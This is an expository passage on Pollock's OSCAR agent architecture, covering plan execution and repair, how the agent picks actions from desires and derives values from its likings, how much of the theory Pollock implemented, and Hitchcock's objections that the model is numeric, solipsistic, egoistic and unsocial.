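Agents rarely work out all the details of a plan before they begin. Pollock thinks most plans are like the baker's plan, which left open whether to turn on the oven or fetch the flour first. Someone who plans to make coffee does not decide in advance where to put their feet on the way to the kitchen. They also don't usually plan to start at exactly 3:07:13 pm, since a few seconds make little difference and a looser plan is easier to fit around new plans. Sometimes the details are not available yet, as when a person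 agrees to meet a friend at the airport on Thursday afternoon before the friend has bought a ticket.

While executing a plan, the agent has to watch what happens and change the plan if something goes wrong. Causal links help it keep the parts that still work. Suppose Horatio has asked the librarian for Beethoven's birthday and reached the clock when a friend calls him away before he can read it. The link between going to the clock and reading it shows that he has to get back there, but nothing has disturbed the link that records his learning the birthday, so he does not need to ask again. Pollock recommends the same approach when an agent withdraws a belief on which a plan depends. If the agent has kept track of where it used the belief, it may be able to repair the plan instead of starting again.

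Because the agent may never finish looking for conflicts, Pollock has it act on its present conclusions. It keeps searching for flaws, but at a fairly low priority so that the search does not displace other thinking. The agent will therefore sometimes act on a bad plan. If Horatio had set off for the clock before noticing the flaw in his first merged plan, he would have had to walk back to the library.

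OSCAR requires stronger justification for a conclusion when more is at stake, but this requirement does not determine how long the agent should keep checking for flaws before it acts. As Hitchcock explains Pollock's theory, an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise or reason, so a long search that finds no flaws does not strengthen the conclusion.

The agent also needs a way to choose what to do at each moment. In his 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry*, Pollock has it act on its strongest current desire. If the desire comes from an adopted plan, its strength should match the value of the rest of the plan. Other desires come from built-in dispositions, such as the disposition to relieve hunger. Hitchcock objects that someone with a limited supply of water may have a strong desire to drink it and only a weak desire to save it, even though saving it is necessary for survival. A rational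 agent should be able to override the stronger desire. Pollock seems to assume that a fully rational agent would lose the desire to drink on judging that it was better to wait. A designer might be able to build a machine that works this way, but people stay thirsty after making that judgment, so they need to be able to override the desire.

### How much Pollock implemented

Pollock had a working version of the OSCAR architecture by the early 1990s and later added a goal-regression planner. He described the planner as roughly equivalent to UCPOP and "not particularly impressive", but thought it showed that an agent could plan by reasoning. In *Planning Agents*, he wrote that it was about ten times slower than a comparable conventional planner. The planner did not compare plans by expected value, and its only scheduling was ordering the steps.

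Pollock deliberately did not implement the master plan. In *Against Optimality*, he says that more theoretical work has to come first and calls his sketch of a possible program highly speculative. When he wrote a later overview, which cites work from 2008, he was still designing a planner that used probabilities and values. The overview also lists rules for reasoning about the execution of plans as work still to be done, and leaves the agent's sensors and moving parts to other specialists. The 1998 planner is therefore evidence that his method of constructing plans works, but it did not test his account of how to choose between plans or carry them out.

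### Where the values come from

To compare plans, the agent needs numbers for how good their outcomes are. In Pollock's theory, these numbers come from how much the agent likes the situations it believes itself to be in. The purpose of rationality is to make the world more to the agent's liking. Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), considers this an advance on theories that treat desires as the final authority, because it explains how a desire can be irrational, as when an addict would be better off without the craving. He also raises several objections.

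The first is that people do not seem to attach numbers to their likings. Pollock proposes to derive the numbers from comparisons. He thinks people can tell whether they prefer a holiday to a day at work by more than they prefer tea to coffee. Hitchcock accepts that people can make such comparisons but doubts the further assumptions needed to turn them into a numerical scale. In his 1999 paper, Hitchcock was surprised to find that people could easily rate how good they felt from 1 to 10. That gives Pollock some support, but it does not show that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9, and expected values depend on this. An agent with only a ranking can tell that a meeting matters more than a film, but not whether a 40% chance of making the meeting is worth giving up the film.

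Hitchcock also calls the model solipsistic because it makes no provision for agents to talk to one another. Pollock could reply that it needs no special provision, since he lists talking to others among the ways an agent can find things out and treats the word of a reliable colleague as a reason for belief. This covers asking and being told, but Pollock does not explain how two agents could discuss a plan and agree on one.

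Hitchcock objects on moral grounds that the agent is egoistic. It may care about others, as most parents care about a sick baby, but only because it happens to like situations in which they are well. Nothing in the theory makes a parent's indifference to the baby's health irrational. "Morally speaking," Hitchcock writes, "Pollock's 'rational agent' is a monster." A defender could answer that the theory is about how to pursue values, and that a designer can give an agent kinder ones. Kinder values would make the agent behave better, but this answer would not satisfy someone who thinks that rationality itself requires concern for others.

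Finally, Hitchcock calls the model unsocial because its agents cannot belong to groups that make decisions together, such as a family or a professional association. Pollock's rule compares master plans only by their value to a single agent, so a committee cannot use it to reach a decision when its members have different plans and value the outcomes differently. An agent could still cooperate with other people by including their expected actions in its own master plan.
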